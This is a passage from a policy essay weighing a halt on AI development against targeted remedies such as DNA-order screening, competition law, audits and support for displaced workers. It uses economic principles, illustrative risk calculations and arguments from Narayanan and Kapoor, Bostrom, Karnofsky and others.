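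Legislators can postpone this dispute with a vague condition, such as the data-center bill's clause about ensuring Americans' safety and prosperity. Sunstein (2007) considers agreement on abstract principles, such as freedom of speech, crucial to making constitutions (*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*). Courts can then spend many years working out what the words mean, but an agency enforcing a halt would have to decide much sooner, perhaps when a company asked to train its next model. An expiry date would at least let voters reconsider. If the halt ended after two years unless a majority renewed it, supporters wouldn't have to agree in advance on when to end it, though they would still have to agree on what it covered.

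## Does each risk have a cheaper remedy of its own?

Someone can accept that all four risks are real and distinct and still oppose a halt, because each risk may have a less disruptive remedy. A government can require companies to screen orders for DNA to guard against home-made pandemics, and it can support people who lose their jobs. Neither measure stops anyone from training a more capable AI system. If such remedies work well, there is little danger left for a halt to remove, and its benefits may no longer outweigh its downsides.

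### Fixing the problem at its source

Economists call this reasoning the targeting principle. Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* traces it to a 1963 article by Bhagwati and Ramaswami, who showed that a government should address a domestic economic problem directly rather than by restricting trade. Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, compare using trade policy for such purposes to "acupuncture with a fork".

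Suppose exhaust fumes are making people ill. Each unit of exhaust does $100 of harm, and each extra imported car adds 5 units. If the government can tax only imports, the best tariff is 5 × $100, or $500 a car. The tariff reduces exhaust, but it also puts off buyers who would have driven little, and it does nothing about dirty cars made domestically. A tax of $100 on each unit of exhaust works better, because every driver pays for the harm they do and can pay less by driving less or buying a cleaner car.

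Costinot and Werning's formula shows how the two taxes are related. Applied to the cars, it is

tariff = (H − T) × Δe/Δm,

where H is the harm from a unit of exhaust, T is the tax on that unit, and Δe/Δm is the extra exhaust from one more imported car. If T is $100, the best tariff is zero. But if lobbyists keep the tax down to $70, drivers do not pay for $30 of the harm, and the formula gives a tariff of $150.

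The targeting principle allows a broad remedy for whatever harm remains after targeted ones, which for AI is the residual risk. Costinot and Werning don't exempt technology from this reasoning, and they mention robots and artificial intelligence as cases where a society might want to limit progress.

The principle is still a problem for advocates of a halt. The Fraser Institute's *The Principle of Targeting in Energy and Environmental Policy* argues that many environmental rules restrict things the state has no legitimate interest in. A critic could say the same of a rule against training larger models, because the harm in the cumulative case's four risks comes mostly from what people later do with a model, and most users will do nothing harmful.

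Costinot and Werning describe two limits to the principle. First, a government may be unable to act directly on a problem whose source is abroad. No country can tax foreign carbon emissions directly, for example, so a tariff may be its best tool. Second, more targeted policies may not exist, because governments can't design a separate tax for every kind of worker.

Both limits apply to AI. A criminal can order DNA from a country that doesn't require screening, and a law against AI-enabled coups does little good if the government enforcing it is planning one. But a national halt can't reach foreign developers either, so the first limit supports only the case for an international halt.

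### One instrument for each goal

The targeting principle often appears alongside a result from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who showed that a government generally needs at least as many policy instruments as it has targets. *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule* applies this to a central bank using an interest rate to control both inflation and employment. With only that one instrument, the bank will generally miss both targets.

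A halt is also a single instrument, so it can't be adjusted separately for each risk. Suppose each year of a halt lowered the risk from misuse by 1 percentage point and the risk from social harms by half a point, and a government wanted to lower each by exactly 2 points. A two-year halt would meet the first target and a four-year halt the second, but no single length would meet both. A two-year halt combined with a programme for displaced workers might meet both.

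Under Tinbergen's rule, a government needs at least as many policy instruments as it has exact targets. The rule is sometimes shortened to "one instrument for each goal", but it doesn't require a separate policy for each problem. Most instruments affect several targets at once, and a government can choose a combination that achieves them all. Someone who makes a cumulative case usually has one goal, to make the total risk as low as is worthwhile, rather than a set of exact targets, so one instrument might be enough. The targeting principle is therefore the more serious problem for a halt.

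### From existing law to resilience

Opponents of a pause applied this reasoning to AI soon after the open letter of March 2023. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, from three American think tanks, argued that existing legal systems could probably manage many uses of AI through civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and industry-specific rules. They added that courts and regulators could develop new tools "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise".

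That approach suits harms that a society can suffer once and then correct. For example, a regulator can recall a talking toy that gives children dangerous advice. The approach doesn't suit a pandemic, which can't be recalled, or a coup, since judges can't easily punish plotters who have already replaced them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed a fuller alternative, starting with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In their sense, a "normal" technology can still be important. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI to electricity, but expects its effects to take decades because companies and institutions have to reorganize before they can make much use of it.

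Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Some of their measures support institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press. Others give governments more technical expertise, require developers to be open about high-stakes systems, protect whistleblowers, or set up early warning systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour wide access to AI, including through open models, which anyone can download and run. They expect all of these measures to help however AI develops, except wide access, which they recommend cautiously because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

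"AI as Normal Technology" rejects what it calls nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open models. It argues that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that falling costs make such limits ever harder to enforce. It also warns that if everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw can affect them all. A halt would face the same enforcement problem, but the objection about depending on a few models applies less directly, since a halt would stop the leading companies along with everyone else.

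In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary government action. The paper gives three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it acts on harms that people only anticipate, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and it bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger the justification it needs. Even if a legislature passed a halt in the usual way, the halt would still show the first two signs.

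Narayanan and Kapoor explain their wariness with historical examples. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that after terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted broader surveillance by the FBI.

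They add that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. This is a good argument against relying on one company to restrict access to its model. It is a weaker argument against an enforced halt, which would also apply to developers of open models and would fail for this reason only if some of them ignored it.

Resilience needs legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record on it "underwhelming". In his undated slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan was more optimistic about readiness for catastrophic risks, writing that "we have work to do but we're on track". The two judgements are compatible if other institutions are making up for the government, but that would be difficult for a school or a small hospital.

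Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. But the case for targeted remedies doesn't depend entirely on AI being normal. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on LessWrong calls the view of AI as merely a new tool deeply wrong, yet thinks the policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down our defences while adversaries improve their attacks would be especially dangerous.

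### Misuse

The most obvious remedy for misuse is to train models to refuse harmful requests. Developers already do this, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such training extremely brittle and doubt that anyone can fix it, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. To steal a password, a fraudster might use AI to gather details about a company's employees and write one of them a persuasive email. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the model that writes the email can't tell whether it is for fraud or marketing.

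A model could judge requests better if it knew more about its users, for instance by reading their search history, but anyone who broke into the system could then steal that history. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals reduce harmful outputs and deter casual attackers. Their argument seems stronger for email than for biological weapons, since a request for help making a virus more contagious has far fewer innocent explanations than a request for a persuasive email.

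They would place the main defences later in the attack. Email filters can catch the fraudster's message, browsers can block his fake website, and training can teach employees not to give him a password. These defences work whether or not he used AI.

Their best evidence comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Companies responded with better software, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws. Automated tools have outperformed unaided humans at finding flaws for years, and they became important for defense because defenders could use them too.

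This record shows that defenders can adapt, but not that they will keep up with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. A software company can fix its product within days of discovering a flaw, while a hospital may take months to install the fix.

For biological weapons, the leading remedy is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Jason Gammack, who works for a company that makes synthetic DNA, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

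Gammack thinks screening has two weaknesses. It is largely voluntary, so a company that skips it saves money and may win the orders that careful companies turn away. And AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases, or help someone split it into harmless-looking pieces. Screening may therefore become less effective as AI improves, so a halt might preserve a remedy that more capable systems would otherwise weaken.

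American law is moving towards compulsory DNA screening. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a new government policy covers federally funded science, and Congress would have to pass a law to cover the rest. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would have the Secretary of Commerce require companies to screen orders and customers.

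In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) finds that screening has support from both American parties and from industry. She also warns of deadlock in Congress, limits on American jurisdiction, and the risk that companies will gain too much influence over the rules. Foreign companies might still adopt screening if they needed it to sell in the United States.

Screening could lower the risk by keeping people from getting the materials they need. In the invented example of 500 people who each want to start a pandemic, the overall risk is 4.9%. It would fall to 2.0% if screening stopped 60% of the people who would otherwise have obtained the materials, but only to 3.9% if it stopped 20%.

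Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by then. The industry could miss these targets.

Suppose it meets them, so that 80% of companies screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order. An attacker who picks one company at random then fails 72% of the time. If all 500 people tried only once, the risk of a pandemic would fall to 1.4%. But if each of them tried three companies, and nobody warned the other companies about refused orders, 63% would get their DNA from at least one, and the risk would fall only to 3.1%. Persistent attackers can undo much of the benefit of screening. Keeping them from learning which companies are careless, another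 of Monrad and colleagues' goals, helps, but companies telling one another about suspicious customers would help more.

DNA screening also does nothing about fraud or attacks on power grids, so a low risk of pandemics wouldn't mean a low risk of misuse.

### Power concentration

Most remedies for power concentration are old. Competition law can stop the largest AI company from buying its closest rival. Independent auditors can look for hidden instructions that make a model serve its owner at the expense of its users. Limits on government use of AI can require a human official to approve every arrest or attack, which preserves a chance that someone will refuse. Barak worries that officials who never leak or resign would remove that chance.

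Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend having several regulators instead of one, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and open models to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is support several of these measures. Yet in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had still seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety research, even though both sides of their debate with Thompson could agree on such action.

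It is also hard to tell whether these remedies work. If a regulator blocks a merger, we can count the companies that remain, but five companies with the same investors and the same government customer may barely compete. An auditor who finds no hidden instructions in a model may have missed instructions that were carefully hidden. A law against misusing AI in government could seem to work for years and then fail in a critical emergency.

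Competition law barely applies to states. An army or a secret police force can gain power over everyone, not only over customers as a company can, and the government sets the limits on that power. If the people in charge want more power, they can repeal the limits or ignore them. The remedy then depends on courts, elections and a free press, which concentrated power would weaken.

A halt has some advantage against the risk of a coup because it can take effect before anyone has the systems that would make one easy. It loses that advantage if it exempts armies and intelligence services.

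### Gradual disempowerment

A remedy for gradual disempowerment has to preserve or replace the influence people now get from their work and taxes. A government could reserve certain decisions for people, such as sentencing a defendant or setting a budget. It could tax AI companies and distribute the proceeds, or give every citizen shares in the companies. Statisticians could track how much of the economy and the state still depends on people, so voters would notice a decline.

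Narayanan and Kapoor propose little that directly addresses a general loss of human influence. Their long list of systemic dangers includes job losses, inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding, but not this risk. That is consistent with their expectation that organizations will keep people in control of important decisions. They do recommend training workers in skills that become more valuable as automation spreads, and strengthening safety nets for those who lose out.

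A safety net replaces a worker's income but not her bargaining power. Suppose AI does all the work in a country and the state sends every citizen a generous monthly payment. Workers can strike against a government that mistreats them if the country depends on their labor, but these citizens would have no labor to withhold. The government could cut the payment if it stopped caring what they think. Shares in AI companies would be harder to take away, but their value would still depend on courts willing to protect the owners.

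Rules that keep people in charge have a different weakness. A manager who must approve 2,000 decisions a day from an AI system that is nearly always right will soon approve them without reading. Her signature satisfies the rule, but the system is making the decisions. A country that required slower, more careful human decisions might also lose business to one that didn't, and would be under pressure to relax its rules.

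The remedies for disempowerment seem the least developed of the four, judging by whether a remedy consists of a specific action, whether somebody has the authority to carry it out, and whether a test could show if it works. DNA screening meets all three criteria, since companies can check orders, the American bill makes a department responsible for enforcement, and testers can place dangerous orders to see who fills them. Competition law and audits have specific actions and people to carry them out, but weaker tests. For disempowerment, even the action is uncertain, because it isn't clear which decisions people need to keep or how much influence is enough.

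By this standard, the remedies for disempowerment look the least developed, but they might still work. Votes and property rights have protected people with little economic power, including pensioners. But pensioners have working relatives and once worked themselves, so we can learn little from their example about a society in which nobody's work is necessary.

A halt is easier to specify because it would delay the systems that make people unnecessary, whichever decisions turn out to matter. But the risk would return when the halt ended unless somebody used the delay to find a better remedy.

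### Social harms

Existing law already covers some social harms. Older applicants can sue an employer that uses AI to reject them because of their age, under the same laws that forbid a human manager to do so. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, because they have to pay for the harm they cause.

Liability works only if a victim can show what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that after a car crash, investigators can often trace the cause to a faulty part, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so companies have had less reason to change it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, and they warn that unclear rules about causation can discourage useful products.

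A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself is more like the faulty car, because a court can read the conversation. Lawmakers can also require companion apps to check users' ages or refer users to a crisis counsellor. A reporting form like the one planned in Florida could help regulators find such cases. A court would have no comparable record of how a million fake videos made people slightly less willing to believe the news.

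AI may not be the main cause of disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes for a December 2024 essay, listed in *At a glance*, and concluded in its title that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". If they are right, neither a halt to AI development nor a rule aimed only at AI would do much about it. Newer tools could change that conclusion, since a 2024 study can't show the effects of cheaper and more convincing videos.

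For lost jobs, the targeting principle favours helping the workers over stopping the technology. Costinot and Werning studied a similar problem in trade, where imports from China had hurt some American workers. They asked how large a tariff would be worthwhile if the government could otherwise reduce inequality only through income tax. They arrived at a tariff of 0.07%, because large changes in imports had changed relative wages only modestly. If AI has similar effects, taxes and benefits can provide nearly all of the remedy. If AI replaces whole occupations and changes wages much more, the same reasoning would support stronger limits on it.

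According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson agrees with them that AI has so far had little effect on the labour market as a whole. American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. But national averages can hide large losses for a small group, such as young people looking for their first office job.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also tax AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and help publishers negotiate with those companies over the use of their articles. Such payments could keep a local newspaper open, but they wouldn't make its readers trust it. Of the social harms, diffuse loss of trust is probably the one that targeted remedies address least well.

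### How much risk do the remedies leave?

Suppose a government in the running example adopts one targeted remedy for each risk, and the downsides of each remedy are as bad as an extra 0.5 percentage points of catastrophe risk, or 2 points in total. The downsides of a halt are still as bad as 6 points, and a halt still halves whatever risk remains. The table compares remedies that reduce each risk from 5% to 2% with remedies that reduce it only to 4%.

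| | Each risk falls to 2% | Each risk falls to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one catastrophe with the remedies | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| Chance if the government adds a halt | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Points saved by adding the halt | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Points saved minus cost of 6 | −2.2 | +1.3 |

(The points saved come from unrounded figures.)

The halt is worthwhile without the remedies and remains so if they work badly, but not if they work well. The case for a halt fails once the remedies cut each risk by slightly more than a third, to below about 3.2%, even if AI is still not safe at that level.

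Without a halt, the remedies are worth adopting even if they work badly. They would save 3.5 points in that case and 10.8 if they work well, while their downsides amount to only 2. Once a halt is in place, weak remedies would save just 1.9 more points, slightly less than their downsides. A supporter of the halt might therefore be right to oppose a weak remedy, though the difference is too small to detect with any real estimate.

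Real remedies are unlikely to be equally good. Suppose misuse and social harms each fall to 2%, power concentration falls to 4%, and disempowerment stays at 5% because nobody finds a remedy for it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 12.4%, and a halt would lower it by 6.1 percentage points, barely enough to justify the halt. A halt would therefore still be justified with two good remedies out of four, but almost any overlap between the remaining risks would reverse that result.

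The halt might also overlap with the remedies. The table is based on the assumption that a halt halves whatever risk the remedies leave. That is reasonable if screening keeps materials from attackers and a halt keeps better AI from them, since an attacker needs both. But if both measures stop the same amateurs and neither stops a well-funded laboratory, a halt would reduce the risk by less than the table shows.

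Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the whole calculation. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no suitable set of past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. Their argument is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, and an equally good reason to doubt any confident claim that remedies would reduce the risk to 2%.

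Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. DNA screening does well by this standard because it also guards against attackers who don't use AI. A halt does worse because it would give up real benefits if the dangers turned out to be small. But relying on remedies alone also assumes that governments will adopt and maintain them, and so far the American government has given Narayanan and Kapoor little reason to assume that it will.

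## Could one halt do better than several separate remedies?

One halt could do better than several separate remedies if the remedies undermine one another, compete for the same experts, arrive too late, or miss a danger that nobody listed. Supporters of a halt can use any of these points to answer the targeting objection. But a halt has similar problems, and it also gives up benefits that targeted remedies would preserve.

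### When one remedy undoes another

Barak points out that remedies for misuse can conflict with remedies for power concentration. Restricting access to the best models hinders criminals, but it strengthens the few companies that control those models.

Regulators have overlooked conflicts like this before. *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs* (Hoehn and Randall, 1985) describes a study by Lave of two goals for cars, saving fuel and protecting passengers. A lighter car burns less fuel but usually protects its passengers less well in a crash. Lave argued that the structure of regulatory institutions encourages agencies to ignore such conflicts, and that analysts should consider all the effects of a set of rules together.

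In the running example, good remedies lower each risk from 5% to 2%, and a halt is then not worth its downsides. Suppose the remedies for misuse and power concentration partly undo each other, so that those two risks fall only to 4%. Adding a halt would then lower the total risk by 5.6 percentage points, still slightly less than the 6 points lost to its downsides. If the two remedies cancelled each other completely, a halt would lower the total risk by 6.5 points and be worthwhile.

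So this reply works only if the remedies conflict severely, and governments can often avoid that by choosing different ones. DNA screening makes misuse harder without giving anyone control over AI. Outside audits limit what a model's owner can do with it, and they don't give criminals access to the model.

A halt can also concentrate power, depending on whom it exempts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would push AI work from civilian companies to the military, which operates with less transparency and democratic oversight. That could make a coup easier. A halt without exemptions might spread power instead, since small developers could catch up with leaders who had to pause.

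Some critics of a halt worry more about the people who would enforce it than about AI developers. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 blog post, summarizes a debate about pausing AI among people who all considered it dangerous. One of them, the AI researcher Nora Belrose, thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would require some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim, who supports a pause, replied that most treaties do some good and that none has led to tyranny so far. The blogger agreed with Manheim, because global treaties usually fail when countries don't sign or comply, not by creating a tyranny. That record makes tyranny seem less likely, but it also gives us less reason to expect a halt to work.

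### A shortage of experts

Separate remedies need biologists to screen DNA orders, lawyers to block mergers, auditors to examine models and officials to retrain workers. A small government may not have enough of these people. Supporters of a halt can argue that inspectors could count powerful computer chips more easily than they could judge thousands of uses of AI.

How much this helps depends on how many specialists the halt itself needs. Suppose a government has 70 AI specialists. Each remedy needs 40 of them to lower its risk to 2%, but a weak version needs only 10 and lowers the risk to 4%. The government can therefore run one full remedy and three weak ones, which leave a total risk of 13.3%. A halt that needed no specialists would lower the total to 6.8%, and this reduction of 6.5 points would be enough to justify it. If the halt needed 30 specialists, all four remedies would be weak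 and the total would fall only to 7.8%. That reduction of 5.5 points would be too small to justify the halt.

According to *Pause For Thought*, the debaters roughly agreed that to enforce a halt, governments would ban models above a certain size, monitor high-performance chips at home and stop exporting them to countries that refused to take part. This would require inspectors, customs officers, diplomats and people who understand AI well enough to notice evasion. The work would also grow as training became cheaper. The blogger expects that people could eventually train advanced AI on laptops, and inspectors couldn't monitor them all.

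### Remedies that arrive too late

A remedy does little good if the danger arrives before the remedy is ready. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and that it was unrealistic to expect sufficient protection by then. For example, the security needed to keep thieves from stealing a model could take years to build.

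Suppose each 5% risk in the running example is spread evenly over the ten years after a new capability appears, and each good remedy arrives three years late. Each risk then falls to 2.9% instead of 2%, and the total is 11.1% instead of 7.8%. A three-year halt that let the remedies catch up would prevent the extra 3.3 points of risk. If the halt with 6 points of downsides was meant to last ten years, and those downsides build up evenly, a three-year halt would lose only 1.8 points. A short halt could therefore be worthwhile even though the full one is not.

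This assumes that people develop remedies as quickly during a halt as they would without one. Belrose doubts it, at least for research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. She argues that researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that theorizing before such models existed led the field into dead ends. Bostrom likewise expects safety research to progress fastest in the weeks and months after developers first have a system ready to use. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is for developers to reach the new capability quickly and then pause before releasing it widely.

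Belrose and Bostrom mainly discuss loss of control, which the cumulative case leaves out. Their argument also applies to misuse, because testers can ask an unreleased model to help with a cyberattack and see what it does. It applies much less well to gradual disempowerment, because a few months of laboratory testing wouldn't show how voters and employers will behave after ten years of relying on a model.

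### The danger nobody listed

A halt would reduce some dangers that nobody has thought of, whereas a targeted remedy can only be designed for a danger that someone has identified. For example, manufacturers sold the refrigerants known as CFCs for decades before scientists discovered that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, so a list of the dangers of refrigerators written in 1935 would not have included this one.

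Suppose there is a fifth, unknown AI risk, also of 5%, that no remedy addresses. Even if the four known remedies all work well, the total risk is then 12.4%. A halt that also halved the unknown risk would lower the total by just over 6 percentage points, barely enough to justify the halt. If the unknown risk were smaller, the reduction wouldn't be enough.

Nobody can say how large an unknown risk is, and an opponent can reply that a halt might have unknown downsides too, or that AI might bring benefits nobody has listed. General measures, such as building resilience as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would also help with some unforeseen harms. The CFC case partly supports targeted remedies, since governments eventually banned the chemicals and people kept their refrigerators. A supporter of a halt would have to argue that an unforeseen harm from AI might leave no time for such a correction.

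Other known dangers would continue during a halt. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but the chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50%, most likely through engineered diseases. These are one blogger's guesses, and the second covers much milder outcomes than the first. The blogger still thinks short, well-designed pauses could be worthwhile, because they could make AI much safer without leaving the world exposed to the other dangers for long.

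### If the work moves elsewhere

Belrose objects mainly to the pause that governments would probably adopt, which she expects to fall well short of the one supporters want. She predicts that it would leave out some countries, which would invest heavily to get ahead, and that the researchers who care least about safety would move to those countries or work for them remotely. She also expects companies in the countries that paused to look for loopholes in the definition of a banned model, and the question of when to end the pause to become a culture war. These are predictions, but each describes something that companies and governments have done in other industries.

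She also expects a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose the same budget buys twice as much computing power every two years. After a six-year halt on training, a company could afford to train a model with eight times the computing power of the last one, with no models in between to learn from. Social harms might also be worse, since workers would face several years of automation at once. A government could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps, if it could resist pressure to lift it all at once.

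Whether rival countries would keep developing AI depends partly on what they fear. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or pause, with four possible results: both pause willingly, both race, both prefer a shared pause but need to trust each other, or the leader pauses while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are nearly level.

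In this model, the prospect of a catastrophe that would ruin both states can make them both pause. Only some of the harms in a cumulative case threaten both states in this way. An engineered epidemic crosses borders, so each state has reason to want the other to be careful. Unemployment in one country is a much smaller problem for its rival, and may even look like an advantage. A cumulative case might therefore persuade one government to halt without giving it much to offer the other in return for halting too.

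### What people lose by waiting

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed recent argument that delay is harmful. It considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligent system might learn to cure. He compares building such a system to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeded, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. Launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years.

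Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, and his later models allow for waiting while safety research continues. The best delay in years, if every year of life counts equally, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, m₀ is a person's current yearly chance of dying (1 in 40), and m₁ is that yearly chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The speed of safety research is r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year. If the logarithm in the delay formula is zero or negative, the best delay is zero.

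Suppose p is 20%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If it removes half, the best delay is 2.6 years. If it removes 90%, 1.3 years is enough because the work goes quickly. If it removes only 1%, waiting achieves so little that launching immediately is better.

These short delays depend heavily on the death rate. A constant rate of 1 in 40 (2.5%) per year gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the next few years, because most people alive today are young enough to live for decades. The 170,000 daily deaths come to less than 0.8% of the world's population per year. With that lower rate, the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age,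 but still much closer to a decade than to eight months.

Bostrom adds several refinements, such as allowing for people to care less about the distant future or to value the first extra decade of life more than the hundredth. He also points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He leaves future generations to later work, but counting them would make extinction much worse and would probably favour more caution.

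His argument suggests that the 6 points in the running example might be too low. At current rates, roughly 7.5% of the world's population would die during a ten-year halt. If AI would certainly have led to medicine that saved them, that loss alone would be comparable to a 7.5% risk of killing everyone. With a one-in-four chance of such medicine, the loss would be about 2 points, which could fit within the 6. The loss would count for more if the catastrophes in the example were less bad than everyone dying, as some of them surely are.

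### Good parts can make a bad package

Governments usually evaluate policies one at a time. Hoehn and Randall found that valuing each part of a large programme separately and then adding up the results most often overstates the total benefit and leads regulators to choose the wrong priorities. A case study in their 1982 paper, *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Program Benefit in a Complex Policy Environment*, also suggested that treating the parts as independent is generally a mistake. They developed the argument further in *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test* (1989).

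Hoehn and Randall cite work by Braeutigam and Noll on freight price regulation, in which adding up separate effects misstated the net result by 300% to 400%.

A bundle of AI remedies could fail in this way. Suppose the risk from misuse is 5%, and a government considers three measures against it: training models to refuse harmful requests, checking users' identities and screening DNA orders. Each would remove 60% of whatever misuse risk remained, and each has downsides as bad as 1.6 points of risk. Any one of them alone would lower the risk to 2%, saving 3 points, so all three pass the test. The separate savings add up to 9 points, although the total risk was only 5 points.

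Together, the three measures would lower the risk to 0.32%, saving 4.68 points but losing 4.8, so the package fails. Hoehn and Randall describe two ways to avoid this mistake. The analyst can evaluate the whole package at once, or evaluate the measures in sequence, assuming each time that the earlier ones are already in place. Evaluated in sequence, the first measure saves 3 points and passes, while the second saves only 1.2 and fails.

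This is a fair warning to anyone who answers a call for a halt with a long list of remedies, but it also applies to the halt, which would be one more item in the sequence. The table compares the options in the running example, using the same good and weak remedies as before.

| Policy | Points saved | Points lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt alone | 8.9 | 6 | +2.9 |
| Good remedies alone | 10.8 | 2 | +8.8 |
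| Good remedies and a halt | 14.6 | 8 | +6.6 |
| Weak remedies alone | 3.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| Weak remedies and a halt | 10.8 | 8 | +2.8 |

Every option is better than doing nothing, so an official who applied only that test to each policy would adopt them all, even though good remedies do better without a halt.

### The mercury rule

A cumulative case credits a halt with reducing several risks, even if people adopt it mainly because of one. American regulators have argued for years about whether to count such side benefits. In 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a rule limiting mercury from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could value the benefits of reducing mercury at only $4 million to $6 million a year. But the equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles that cause heart and lung disease, and counting the benefits of removing those particles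 raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

In 2020, the agency withdrew its finding that the rule was "appropriate and necessary". It argued that side benefits shouldn't justify a mercury rule when other parts of the law already dealt with particles. This is close to the targeting objection, which here would mean regulating particles directly.

The economist Joseph Aldy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that analysts should count side benefits like any other benefit. A person whose heart attack the rule prevents is equally well off whatever the rule's official purpose was. They found that side benefits had decided whether measured benefits exceeded costs in half of the major clean-air rules they examined. If there is a cheaper way to reduce particles, analysts should evaluate it as an alternative, but they should still count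 the mercury rule's side benefits.

On this view, advocates can count everything a halt would achieve, including preventing harms that a less burdensome law could have prevented but that no legislature will address. They cannot count harms that existing remedies will already prevent, and they must compare the halt with the best available alternative. In the running example, having good remedies in place cuts the benefit credited to the halt from 8.9 points to 3.8. Merely describing good remedies doesn't reduce the halt's benefit, though it does give the government a better option to adopt.

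### Which pause, and when

Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. His ideal pause would be global and legally enforced, and would stop work on more capable general systems, the chips most useful for training them, and research that makes training more efficient. It would end once developers could clearly go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and a new pause would begin before the next dangerous step.

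He was much less sure about a partial pause. Some countries might not join, or a ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve chips and methods, making progress unusually fast once the ban ended. If nobody enforced the pause, the most careful developers would stop while the least careful continued. But a complete pause has bigger downsides. One commenter thought that a ten-year pause that included chips would effectively dismantle the chipmaker Nvidia and eliminate many jobs.

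Karnofsky thought an American law against training models larger than today's would probably be good if the public broadly supported it and it was meant to last until scientists could show that the risks were limited. He thought this would be true even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined, because the law would signal to other governments how serious the danger was. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

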